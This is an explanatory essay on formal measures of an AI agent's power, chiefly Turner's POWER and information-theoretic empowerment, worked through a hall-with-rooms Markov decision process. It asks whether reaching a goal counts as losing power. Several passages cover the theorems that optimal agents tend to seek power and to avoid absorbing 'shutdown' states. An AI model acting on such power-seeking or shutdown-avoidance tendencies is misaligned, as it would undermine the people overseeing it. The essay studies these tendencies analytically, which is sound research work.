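# Potential and Exercised Power: Does an Agent Lose Power When It Achieves Its Goal?

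## What it means to finish a goal and lose options

In research on AI agents, power usually means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) took that definition from philosophy in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. It treats power as a disposition, which an agent can have without using. They and others have turned the definition into formulas that give a situation a high number if the agent could still bring about many different things, and a low number if little is left for it to do. This creates a problem when an agent achieves its goal, because reaching one outcome often makes the others unreachable.

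An agent is in a hall with three doors. At each step it can wait or enter room A, B or C. No room has a way out. The agent wants to be in room A, so it goes in. Has it lost power?

An agent that has entered room A has arguably lost power. Before, it could have ended up in any of the rooms or stayed where it was, and now it can only be in A. If it later wanted something else, it could do nothing about it. One can also argue that it has lost no power, because it cared about the open door only as a way into the room, and an agent that kept every door open forever would never get into the room it wanted. The disagreement is partly about what "power" means. But people use the formulas to predict and shape behavior, so the number they return for an agent in room A matters.

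### The hall in numbers

Researchers usually model such a situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of *states* (the possible situations), a set of *actions*, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The hall example has four states: the agent is in the hall, in A, in B or in C. If the agent waits in the hall, it stays there, and if it chooses to enter a room, it is certain to end up in that room. Once it is in a room, every action leaves it there. A state that the agent cannot leave by any action is called an *absorbing state* or terminal state. The hall is not an absorbing state because the agent can leave it, although it can also stay as long as it likes.

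A state includes everything that affects what can happen next, which here is only the agent's position. It doesn't include why the agent entered A or whether it meant to. So a formula that depends only on the state must give the same number to an agent that entered A on purpose and one that entered by accident.

The field represents a goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state. For the goal "be in room A", the reward is 1 in A and 0 everywhere else. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes an agent's possible future tasks in this form because more complex tasks can often be broken down into such simple ones. Turner and colleagues allow any assignment of numbers to states, so an agent might get 1 in A and 0.6 in B if B is an acceptable second choice.

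An agent that stays in A collects a reward of 1 at every step, so without discounting its total reward would grow without limit. The *discount rate*, γ, keeps the total finite. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. We use γ = 0.9 for the hall throughout, so a reward now counts in full, a reward one step away counts 0.9 and a reward two steps away counts 0.81. Discounting can represent impatience, or a one-in-ten chance at each step that everything stops.

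The *optimal value* of a state, written V\*, is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards that an agent could obtain from there for one given goal. It includes the reward at the state itself. For the goal "be in room A":

- V\*(A) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10
- V\*(hall) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- V\*(B) = V\*(C) = 0

The hall is worth 9 because the best plan from there is to enter A at once. Waiting a step first would lower the value to 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

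Entering A raises the optimal value from 9 to 10 for the agent's actual goal. If the agent had wanted B or C instead, the same step would have lowered the value from 9 to 0. If it had wanted to be in the hall, the value would have fallen from 10 to 0. Several measures of power reduce these four changes to one number, and they differ in which changes they count and how.

Optimal value can overstate an agent's power because it assumes the best possible policy, whether or not the agent could find it. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some choice of ticket wins, so some policy wins, yet hardly anyone would say a ticket buyer has the power to win. They also define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In the hall, the two measures give the same result as long as the agent knows which door is which.

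### Completion and foreclosure

The question about room A runs two events together. *Goal completion* is the event of an agent reaching the state, or set of states, it was aiming for. *Foreclosure* is the loss of other reachable outcomes that an action brings about, whether or not it completes a goal. In the hall both happen in the same step, but small changes to the story pull them apart:

| | Other outcomes lost | Other outcomes kept |
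|---|---|---|
| **Goal reached** | The agent wants A and enters A, which has no way out | The agent wants A and enters it through a door that opens both ways |
| **Goal not reached** | The agent wants A and falls into B, which has no way out | The agent wants A and waits in the hall |

The left-hand column is the useful one for testing a measure. An agent that wanted A but ended up in B has just as few options left as an agent that wanted A and reached it. If a measure drops by the same amount for both, it detects the loss of options but not whether the agent achieved its goal.

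An agent may lose options at the moment it finishes its goal even though the goal did not require the loss. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give two examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In one, an agent has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, and a vase stands in the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. By default, the first agent breaks the vase and the second breaks eggs, and both actions are irreversible. The first agent could walk around the vase and arrive a little later, but the second cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. The hall is like the omelette case, since the agent cannot be in A and keep B available. The hall would be like the vase case only if it had a second, longer route into A that left a way back.

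Completion also requires a moment at which the goal is settled, and not every goal has one. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use the simplest kind of goal, a set of states in which the goal counts as attained. For example, entering either room completes the goal "be in A or B". Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, also allow goals about the whole path, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee. They count a goal as complete at the first step where events so far guarantee it. A goal of reaching a room is therefore complete on entry, while "never enter the room" is complete only at the end of the period under study. An agent in the hall with the second kind of goal keeps its options open by pursuing it, so the conflict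 in the original example never arises. A reward function that gives different rewards in different places may have no moment of completion at all.

### Having power, using it, and getting one's way

Some of the disagreement about room A arises because people use "power" or "control" to mean three different things. *Potential power* is what an agent could still bring about from its present state. *Exercised control* is the difference the agent's choices made to what happened. *Success* is the agent getting the outcome it wants, however it came about.

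Suppose the floor of the hall is a conveyor belt that carries everyone into A, whatever they do. An agent that wants A succeeds without controlling anything. If the floor is ordinary but the agent misreads the signs and walks into B, its choice fully determines the outcome, but it doesn't get what it wanted. An agent that wants a room but stands in the hall forever keeps its options and never achieves its goal.

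*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a study of how a person can lose control to an AI system that only gives advice, requires an acceptable measure of power to distinguish control from success. The measure must capture "steering, not luck", meaning the ability to make outcomes different rather than the value of the outcomes already reachable. An agent on the conveyor belt has an excellent reachable outcome but no ability to change it. The paper also warns that a single notion of power, applied to both adviser and advised, could miss a message that changes nothing and still forecloses options, with no visible event to mark the loss.

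Theorists of voting and collective decisions have met the same problem. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) recounts a 2005 argument by Braham and Holler that power is a matter of potential and should not be confused with actual outcomes, which depend on people's preferences. The paper proposes holding everyone else's preferences fixed and varying only those of the agent in question. In the hall example, this means asking where the agent would have ended up if it had wanted to be in room B. It would have ended up in B on an ordinary floor, but still in A on the conveyor belt. Much of the disagreement about room A is over whether to apply this test to the moment before the agent entered or the moment after.

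Exercised control is the hardest of the three to express in a formula. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues list several quantities, from how much influence a person could exercise to how attainable that person's possible goals are, but say that none of them is "the amount of control the human exerted".

### What people use the measures for

One use is to predict whether AI agents will seek power. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. It finds that an agent with randomly generated goals will more likely than not choose a path that strictly widens this range. This result allows exceptions, and an agent one step from its goal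 is an obvious candidate.

This matters for shutdown, because an absorbing state in these models often represents an agent that someone has switched off. A room without an exit has the same mathematical form, and the two differ only in the reward function. Turner and colleagues use the example of Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a "game over" state that the player cannot leave. If the game's rules are fixed and the rewards vary, staying alive tends to be the better choice. But if the reward function gives reward only in the "game over" state, running into the ghost achieves the goal.

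Designers also use measures of lost options to discourage side effects, by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to how far its actions have moved the world from some baseline. If the measure counts completing the task as a loss, the agent is penalized for doing what the designer asked. A strict rule is worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent forbidden ever to make its starting state unreachable could not break eggs to make an omelette, however high the reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* instead gives the agent an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible, weighted as heavily as it can be while still letting the agent finish the current task. The designer then balances completing the task against losing options by tuning this weight by hand.

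The newest use is in designing AI assistants that preserve people's power, where it is the person who finishes goals and loses options. Heitzig and Potham analyze an assistant that receives an irreversible command. The command may be a mistake, and obeying it would leave the person unable to reverse the choice, so the assistant has a reason to ask for confirmation. It also has a reason to obey eventually, because otherwise the person could never attain the goal the command was meant to serve. In their worked example, where the person errs one time in ten and the discount rate is 0.99, the assistant asks for confirmation once. How long such an assistant should delay depends on how its measure scores a person who has got what they asked for. If that score is too low, the assistant has a motive to keep people from finishing things. A measure based only on whether people get what they currently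 want would have the opposite defect, because it would register no loss if the assistant removed all their other options.

### Two variants of the hall

Two variations on the example help show what affects a given measure. In the first, the doors work both ways, so an agent in a room can stay there or go back to the hall. Moving from one room to another therefore takes two steps.

In the second, the agent spends exactly one step in whichever room it enters and then moves to an empty final state that it can never leave. "Be in room A" now gives a reward of 1 only once. A meal or a holiday is more like this than like a room without an exit. The table gives the optimal values for four possible goals as the agent moves from the hall into A and then to the final state (last column).

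| Goal | No way out (hall → A) | Two-way doors (hall → A) | Passed through once (hall → A → final state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in A | 9 → 10 | 9 → 10 | 0.9 → 1 → 0 |
| Be in B | 9 → 0 | 9 → 8.1 | 0.9 → 0 → 0 |
| Be in C | 9 → 0 | 9 → 8.1 | 0.9 → 0 → 0 |
| Be in the hall | 10 → 0 | 10 → 9 | 10 → 0 → 0 |

If the doors are two-way, the agent can still reach every room, but the values for B and C fall slightly because those rooms are now a step further away and discounting lowers the value of outcomes that take longer to reach. A measure that uses a discount rate can therefore show a small loss even when every outcome is still available.

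The pass-through version separates the moment of completion from what comes after it. In the original hall, the value of 10 in room A consists of 1 for the present step and 9 for the steps ahead. In the pass-through version, the value is 1, all of it from the present step. The final state has no value for the goals in the table, but a goal of being in the final state itself would be worth 8.1 from the hall, 9 from any room and 10 on arrival.

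## POWER: average optimal value with the present reward taken out

The best-known formula for an AI agent's power starts from optimal value but leaves out the reward for the present step. It goes back to *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), the first version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. According to a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Turner had been trying to explain why attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting an agent's side effects, worked as well as it did.

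### The definition

The formula starts from *average optimal value*. This is the optimal value of a state s, averaged over a probability distribution of goals:

average optimal value of s = E[V\*(s)]

E stands for the average over goals drawn from a distribution, which can range from certainty about a single goal to complete ignorance. Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, which explains the sixth version of the paper, compares taking this average to looking at the state from behind a "veil of ignorance" about the reward function.

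Turner and colleagues see two problems with average optimal value as a measure of power. It includes a reward for the agent's initial presence in the state, over which the agent has no control. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. For an agent in the hall that wants to be in one of the rooms, it is 9 at a discount rate of 0.9, 99 at 0.99 and 999 at 0.999, although the agent can do exactly the same things each time. Their measure, POWER, corrects both:

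POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s), the reward in the present state, leaves a sum of rewards that starts one step ahead. The weights on those rewards are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore turns the sum into a weighted average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER, whatever the discount rate.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation, derives the same quantity as a series. Written for an agent that always acts optimally for its goal, it is:

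POWER(s) = (1 − γ) × (average reward one step ahead + γ × average reward two steps ahead + γ² × average reward three steps ahead + …)

The series does not include the present reward, so POWER measures how well the agent would do from the next step onward, averaged over the goals it might have.

Because of discounting, POWER depends on how soon the agent can use its options as well as on how many it has. Turner's first version compares an agent that can choose between two final states now with one that must wait a step and can then choose among three. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent that waits has more POWER when γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.9, its POWER is 0.725, compared with 0.667 for the other agent.

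### What the subtraction does in the hall

Suppose the goal is room A with probability p, and otherwise room B or C. The agent may know which room it wants, but the distribution represents the uncertainty of whoever applies the formula, or the range of goals they want to consider.

In the hall, each of these goals has an optimal value of 9, so the average is also 9. None of them gives a reward yet, so POWER is 9/9 = 1. In room A, the goal of being in A has an optimal value of 10 and the other two have 0, so the average is 10p. Subtracting the average present reward, p, and dividing by 9 gives a POWER of (10p − p)/9 = p.

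So average optimal value rises when the agent enters A if 10p > 9, or p > 0.9. POWER goes from 1 to p, so it stays the same if the goal is certain (p = 1) and falls otherwise.

The threshold is 0.9 because that is the agent's discount rate. At any discount rate γ, average optimal value is γ/(1 − γ) in the hall and p/(1 − γ) in room A, so entering A counts as a gain only if p is greater than γ. For an agent with a discount rate of 0.99, the observer would have to be more than 99 percent sure that A was the goal. The more weight an agent gives to the distant future, the smaller the share of its value that comes from the present step, and the less it matters whether the formula includes that step.

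The two measures differ most clearly when the agent only passes through the room. If A is certain to be the goal, average optimal value rises from 0.9 to 1 when the agent enters, because it receives the reward of 1 immediately. POWER falls from 0.1 to 0, the same as in the empty final state that follows, even though the agent is getting the one thing it wanted.

The table gives both measures for all three versions of the hall. In the rows marked "rooms only", the goal is A with probability p and otherwise B or C. In the rows marked "uniform", every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

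| Version of the hall | Goals | Average optimal value (hall → A) | POWER (hall → A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way out | Rooms only | 9 → 10p | 1 → p |
| Two-way doors | Rooms only | 9 → 8.1 + 1.9p | 1 → 0.9 + 0.1p |
| Passed through once | Rooms only | 0.9 → p | 0.1 → 0 |
| No way out | Uniform | 7.7 → 5 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| Two-way doors | Uniform | 7.7 → 7.53 | 0.8 → 0.78 |
| Passed through once | Uniform | 6.55 → 5 | 0.67 → 0.5 |

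With two-way doors, entering A raises average optimal value when p is above about 0.47, because a wrong guess about the goal only adds a short walk. POWER still cannot rise, but it falls by at most 0.1, and this loss goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Turner's dissertation proves that, in this limit, all states have the same POWER if the agent can get from any state to any other.

The pass-through rows also show that a one-off goal contributes little to POWER. An agent in the hall, one step from a reward it will receive only once, has a POWER of 0.1. This would fall to 0.01 at γ = 0.99, because the formula spreads that single reward over a much longer future.

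### When the subtraction makes no difference

In the uniform rows, entering a room lowers both measures. In the hall, the agent can have the best of the four states, since it can stay there or enter any room, and the best of four independent draws between 0 and 1 averages 0.8. In room A it can get only A's reward, a single draw that averages 0.5.

Turner's first version proves that when rewards are independent and follow the same distribution in every state, POWER is highest in a state from which the agent can reach every state in one step and stay there. It is lowest where only one future is possible. So when the agent walks into A, its POWER drops from the highest value possible in any four-state environment to the lowest.

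The subtraction does not cause this fall. If every state has the same expected reward and the discount rate is fixed, the formula subtracts the same amount from every state's value and multiplies the result by the same positive number, so the ranking of states cannot change. Turner pointed this out in the first version, which assumed identical rewards. There, taking out the present reward only made the scale more convenient.

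In a note added to the blog post in July 2021, Turner explained that the theorems no longer needed the assumption that rewards are independent and identically distributed. The final definition allows any distribution with bounded rewards, so the amount subtracted, once a constant, can now differ from state to state. It is largest where the agent is most likely to have what it wants, so the subtraction determines whether finishing a goal can ever count as a gain. If p is 0.95, average optimal value ranks room A above the hall (9.5 against 9), while POWER ranks it below (0.95 against 1).

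The fall from 0.8 to 0.5 compares an agent that starts in the hall with one that starts in room A, when both have randomly drawn goals. But an agent that chose to go into A did so because A had the highest reward of the four, and the highest of four draws averages 0.8. If an observer sees the agent choose A and updates the distribution to reflect that choice, POWER is 0.8 in both the hall and the room. So POWER falls on average across all the goals the agent might have had, but not across the goals that would have led it to choose A.

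An agent can also lose less POWER because it had less to begin with. An agent that has found only one door scores lower on the variant of POWER that uses only the policies the agent knows about. If it knows only how to wait and how to enter A, it can take the better of two draws, so its score falls from 0.67 to 0.5 when it enters. It could instead raise its score to 0.8 without moving by learning about the other doors.

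### A goal that goes on paying

The subtraction removes only the present reward. An agent that wants to be in room A and stays there will get the same reward at every later step, and those rewards stay in the formula. The room is worth 10 to this agent, and POWER leaves out 1 and keeps 9, so the agent still has a POWER of 1 when its goal is certain.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of distribution can have this effect. In their running example, one of the states is terminal, and it has maximal POWER if the distribution rewards only that state. This fits badly with the idea of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, because an agent in a terminal state cannot affect anything. Its POWER is maximal because it will stay in the only state that is rewarded.

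If the distribution contains only one goal, POWER measures how well things will go and doesn't detect whether the agent has a choice. Take the conveyor belt that carries everyone into A, and suppose the goal is A with probability p. The hall has a POWER of 1 with an ordinary floor and p with the belt, so the measure detects the agent's lack of choice as long as other goals have some weight. When p is 1, the hall has a POWER of 1 with either floor.

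The final theorems deal with this by comparing states over many distributions. Each distribution of rewards has a set of versions, made by swapping the rewards between states in every possible way. One state has more POWER than another for *most* distributions if it has at least as much POWER in at least half of these versions. In the hall example, the single goal of being in A has three counterparts: being in B, in C and in the hall. The hall has a POWER of 1 for all four goals, while room A has a POWER of 1 for one of them and 0 for the other three.

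In the AXRP interview, Turner applied the same idea to Pac-Man. If an objective gives the highest reward for dying to a ghost immediately, swapping that reward with the one for dying on level 53 produces an objective that favors staying alive for now. The same swap works with many other later endings, so objectives that favor staying alive outnumber those that favor dying at once.

This is a good answer to the question of what agents with unknown goals will tend to do. It is less useful for an agent that has just achieved a known goal. The swapped versions describe other agents with other goals, and most of those agents would be worse off in room A.

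### Where the reward for arriving goes

To see why POWER never rewards an agent for finishing, it helps to follow a single goal through one step. If the agent takes the best action, the optimal value of its state is the reward there plus the discounted optimal value of the next state, s′. Moving the present reward to the left and dividing up the next state's value in the same way gives:

V\*(s) − R(s) = γ × E[R(s′) + (V\*(s′) − R(s′))]

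Here E averages over the states the action might lead to. The left-hand side is what POWER measures at s, before rescaling, and it includes R(s′), the reward for arriving at s′. At s′, POWER measures only the inner bracket, which excludes that reward. The reward for reaching A therefore counts toward the hall's POWER but not toward A's.

After rescaling, POWER for a single goal is (1 − γ) times the reward on arrival plus γ times the POWER of the next state. In the original hall, this equals 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. In the pass-through version, it equals 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

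Rearranging once more shows when POWER goes down. If the goal is known and each action has a certain result, the change in POWER over an optimal step is

POWER(s′) − POWER(s) = (1 − γ) × (POWER(s′) − R(s′))

POWER falls when the reward for arriving is higher than the weighted average of the rewards still to come. It stays level when the two are equal, as they are for an agent that stays in A forever. It rises when the agent arrives somewhere on the way to something better. So an agent whose goal is a meal or a holiday loses POWER by achieving it, unless something at least as good comes afterwards.

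### The last step and POWER-seeking

Turner and colleagues use POWER to define power-seeking. An action is more power-seeking than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average. The definition depends only on the POWER of the states that follow the action, so completing the goal does not in itself make an action more power-seeking.

In the pass-through hall, an agent that is certain to want A keeps its POWER at 0.1 if it waits, and its POWER falls to 0 if it goes into A, B or C. Achieving the goal therefore leaves the agent with the same POWER as making the goal impossible, while waiting, which achieves nothing, leaves it with the most. But waiting is a mistake, because it lowers the agent's optimal value from 0.9 to 0.81.

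This is consistent with the theory, because Turner never claimed that agents always maximize POWER. The blog post gives the example of a clown who steals millions of dollars from organized crime and then burns the money. Turner argues that there is no clear answer to whether the clown gained power, because a single policy can seek POWER and throw it away within a few steps, as the clown did by taking the money and then burning it. The post adds that consumers similarly earn money in order to spend it.

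POWER usually rises and then drops. Suppose the agent reaches the original hall through a one-way corridor, three steps long, and rewards are uniform. By a result in Turner's first version, each step of unavoidable delay pulls POWER toward the minimum of 0.5. POWER is about 0.72 at the start of the corridor, then 0.74, 0.77 and finally 0.8 in the hall. It drops to 0.5 if the agent then enters a room. For three out of four reward functions, one of the rooms is the best place to be, so an optimal agent enters that room as soon as it has reached the hall.

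The sixth version proves that in the far-sighted limit, as γ approaches 1, staying put is a maximally POWER-seeking action wherever it is possible, so no action can be expected to increase POWER. An agent can keep its POWER or use it up, and one way to keep it is to stay in the hall forever.

### Whether the agent controlled its presence

POWER excludes the present reward on the grounds that the agent has no control over being in its present state. This is plainly right if an experimenter puts the agent in room A. If the agent walked in, it is right only in the sense that nothing the agent does now can change where it is now. One step earlier, it could have gone somewhere else but chose to enter A.

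One defense of the subtraction is that the hall's POWER included the reward for entering A while the agent could still affect it. A measure of what an agent can still bring about should stop counting an outcome once the agent has brought it about. On that view, the fall from 0.1 to 0 in the pass-through hall is correct, because the agent has used its ability to enter A and has no further use for it.

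But POWER depends only on the state, not on what the agent does next or how it got there. An agent in the hall that never enters a room has the same POWER as one that is about to, and an agent that the wind blew into A has the same POWER as one that walked in.

Putting the present reward back would not fix this, because that reward is evidence of success but not of control. Average optimal value includes 10 for being in room A when A is certain to be the agent's goal. An agent that chose A would get the credit it is denied when the present reward is left out, but so would an agent that the conveyor belt carried there.

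Adding the agent's past to the description of its state wouldn't help either. Suppose room A had two versions, one for agents that walked in and one for agents that the belt delivered. POWER would be the same in both as long as the same things could happen next and the rewards were the same. Distinguishing the two agents requires going back to the hall and varying what they wanted.

So the justification is sound if "no control" means that the agent no longer has any control, but wrong if it means that the agent had no control over how it got there.

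### More POWER on the longer route

An agent can also be right to give up POWER before it has finished anything. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent at a fork. One path leads to a junction from which it can reach three final states, and the other leads directly to a junction from which it can reach only two of them.

With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, POWER is 3/4 at the junction with three final states and 2/3 at the junction with two. These are the average highest rewards in three draws and in two. The path to three final states therefore leads to more POWER, but it is optimal with probability only 1/3, because the agent needs it only if its favorite is the one final state that the direct path misses. The agent can also reach the other two through the larger junction, but that would be a detour.

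On AXRP, Turner gave a more everyday version, in which you can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place and could spend an extra step upgrading the teleporter to include it. The upgrade would give you slightly more power, but you would skip it unless you wanted to go to that place.

The agent that takes the direct path can no longer reach one final state, but it didn't want that state and hasn't yet completed a goal. POWER still falls because the average includes agents that do want it. This case is harder for the measure than room A. In the hall, one could say that the agent exchanged its options for the thing it wanted. At the fork, it hasn't received anything yet, and the choice that reduces POWER is still the better one for most goals.

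The detour depends on the two paths sharing destinations. Turner and colleagues get their stronger results when the choices lead to separate sets of outcomes. The blog post uses a position in Tic-Tac-Toe, with a random reward for each final board. One move continues the game and leaves five more final boards to choose from, while every other move ends the game at once. If the agent cares enough about the future, continuing is optimal for 50 percent of goals, and each move that ends the game is optimal for 10 percent. In this example, an agent with a random goal does tend to keep its options open until it is one move from the board it wants.

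### Turner's later assessment

Turner was cautious about applying the theory to real systems even while developing it. The sixth version of the paper warns that learned policies are rarely optimal in realistic tasks, and that the results do not prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. Turner said on the AXRP podcast that the paper should not by itself significantly change people's views of real-world risk, because it assumes optimal policies and an agent that can observe everything. In his 2022 dissertation, he was more assertive and presented the theory as a reason to take the stakes of aligning AI seriously.

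On May 16, 2023, Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He says the post's narrow technical claims are correct but calls the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Turner directs readers to a separate essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, and to follow-up work that no longer relies on optimal policies.

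The definition of POWER assumes that an agent's reward function is its goal and that the agent pursues this goal optimally. In training, a reward function is a signal that changes how a system behaves, and the system may end up pursuing something else or nothing in particular. An average over reward functions is therefore a poor guide to the goals of trained systems, which weakens the case for using POWER to predict what an AI system will do. The arithmetic of room A still holds, because it follows from the definition alone, and it would apply equally to a person whose options were scored this way.

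## Empowerment when the goal has been reached

POWER depends on which goals are included in the average, whereas empowerment is defined without goals. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions could influence what the agent later perceives. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment* as a utility function that would not need to be redesigned for each new task.

Klyubin and colleagues noticed that several things worth having, such as sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, bring more options. They also pointed to the board game Othello, where players with more available moves do better on average. But counting moves is too crude, since two moves can have the same result and one move can have several possible results. They therefore turned to information theory, which Claude Shannon had developed to study communication.

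### Actions as a message

Imagine that the agent's actions are a message, and that an observer sees only the state some steps later. *Mutual information* is how much the observer learns from this state, on average, about which actions the agent took. One bit is as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In symbols:

I(actions; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome given the actions)

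H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows what the agent did, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they know.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always does the same thing transmits nothing, even if it could have done something else. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the highest value over all possible mixtures of action sequences, which information theorists call the *capacity* of a channel. For a state s and a horizon of n steps:

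empowerment(s) = max I(a₁…aₙ; state after n steps), over all probability distributions of a₁…aₙ

The mixture of actions that gives the maximum is used only to score the state. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, this mixture differs from the actions of an agent that seeks empowerment. The formula measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it wants or goes on to do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as "a measure of possibility, not actual reward".

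In a deterministic world, an agent that can reach N end states has log₂ N bits of empowerment. The formula's second term is zero because the actions determine the outcome. The first term is largest when every reachable end state is equally likely, which the agent could achieve by picking one action sequence for each end state and choosing among them at random.

Counting the places an agent can reach no longer works when chance is involved. If every door in the hall opened onto a random room, the agent could still end up in any of four places, but it would control only whether it stayed or left. Its empowerment would therefore be 1 bit instead of 2.

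### The hall in bits

In the original hall, the agent can be in the hall, A, B or C after one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In room A, it can only stay there, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The table gives the change for all three versions of the hall.

| Version of the hall | One step ahead (hall → A) | Two or more steps ahead (hall → A) |
|---|---|---|
| No way out | 2 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
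| Two-way doors | 2 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| Passed through once | 2 → 0 | 2.32 → 0 |

The last row starts from 2.32 bits at the longer horizon because the empty final state becomes a fifth state the agent could end up in.

An agent that wanted A and fell into B also goes from 2 bits to 0. Empowerment cannot distinguish between these two agents, because their options narrow in the same way. In the row for two-way doors, where the horizon is two steps, an agent that wants A can enter it without losing empowerment, because it can still get everywhere else in time. So empowerment falls when the agent loses options, whether or not it has reached its goal.

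Empowerment separates control from success. On the conveyor belt that carries everyone into A, the agent has 0 bits of empowerment from the start, even if A is its goal. POWER, by contrast, gives the belt the highest possible score if A is certain to be the goal.

One could try to include the goal by changing what the agent perceives. Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment over the agent's sensor readings, so influence the agent never detects does not count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a sensor that registers only the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. If the sensor registers only whether the agent is in room A, its empowerment is 1 bit in the hall, where it can make the reading yes or no, and 0 in room A, where the reading is always yes. The loss is smaller, but the agent still no longer has any influence over what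 it seeks to control.

### The horizon and the path

The table also shows that the result can depend on n, the number of steps one looks ahead. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount rate. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never settles on a value as n grows.

The hall behaves in the same way if the doors are two-way and the agent has to move at every step. Starting from the hall, the agent is in one of the three rooms after an odd number of steps and back in the hall after an even number. Its empowerment in the hall is therefore log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, when the horizon n is odd and 0 when n is even. In room A the values are reversed, so entering A lowers the agent's empowerment by about 1.58 bits when n is odd and raises it by the same amount when n is even.

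Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment ignores control over the path. They compare two environments that have the same empowerment at every horizon, but the agent can choose an intermediate state and a later state independently in only one of them.

This matters for goals that an agent only passes through. Suppose the agent in the pass-through hall cannot wait, so it must pick a room now and move on to the final state one step later. It has 1.58 bits of empowerment one step ahead but 0 bits two steps ahead, because every choice ends in the same place. By the same reasoning, someone choosing between three holidays would have no influence over anything, because they will return home whichever they pick.

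Turner and colleagues suggest fixing this by replacing the end state with the whole path of states. They would consider the paths produced by stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Klyubin and colleagues had already allowed for part of this in 2005, noting that a sequence of sensor readings could replace the final one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also use the full path and let each action depend on what has happened so far.

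With the repair, the person choosing a holiday has 1.58 bits at any horizon. With two-way doors, an agent that can wait has seven paths from the hall and seven from room A, so it has log₂ 7, about 2.81 bits, in either place at horizons of three steps or more. The restriction to stationary policies matters here because, without it, paths that differ only in how long the agent waits would also count. The original hall would then have 2 bits at one step and 4.95 at ten, and its empowerment would grow without limit.

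But the repair does not help an agent in a room with no way out. The agent can follow only one path from there, so its empowerment is 0 under either definition. Turner and colleagues still consider POWER better suited than empowerment to Markov decision processes, because POWER is based on optimal value.

### An agent that keeps its options

In the original hall, an agent that only maximizes empowerment has a motive to stay out of the room it wants, because it has 2 bits of empowerment in the hall and none once it enters. This motive is as strong as its motive to preserve itself, which Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2020) explain in *Goal-Directed Empowerment* by pointing out that death also means zero empowerment.

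Sometimes the two aims coincide. An agent that maximizes empowerment will balance a pendulum or a bicycle upright without any reward for doing so. But the state with the most options is often not the goal, so Catenacci Volpi and Polani combine empowerment with a task. They define *goal-directed empowerment* as

max I(a₁…aₕ; state after h steps), subject to E[Q(s, a₁…aₕ)] ≥ Q̄

Q is the expected total reward if the agent takes those h actions and then acts optimally for its goal. The maximum now ranges only over mixtures of action sequences whose average Q reaches a chosen threshold, Q̄. The measure therefore counts options compatible with doing the task reasonably well.

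The original hall can serve as an example, using the discounted values from earlier, although Catenacci Volpi and Polani do not use discounting. If the agent wants A, entering A has a value of 9, waiting has 8.1, and entering B or C has 0. With no threshold, all four actions can be equally likely, and the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. If the average value has to be at least 8.1, nine-tenths of the best possible value, the maximum is about 1.3 bits. If it has to be 9, the agent can only enter A, so it has 0 bits while it is still in the hall.

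Under this measure, the agent gives up its options when it commits to the goal, before it completes anything. *Active Inference* (2026) makes the same point about agents in general: once an agent chooses its actions to optimize an objective, its range of available actions and its empowerment both shrink.

### When the agent commits

Catenacci Volpi and Polani use the measure to guide an agent's behavior, with a weight, µ, on the task. At µ = 0, the agent seeks only empowerment, and when µ is very large, it follows the optimal policy for the task. They tested values in between on grid worlds. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, its moves sometimes went sideways, and it received a penalty of 1 for every step until it reached the goal.

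In a 9-by-9 grid, an agent looking two steps ahead had an average of 1.93 bits of empowerment at µ = 0. At µ = 128, it behaved optimally and had close to 0 bits in almost every state. At µ = 0.25, it still always reached the goal, but it went through open areas where it could.

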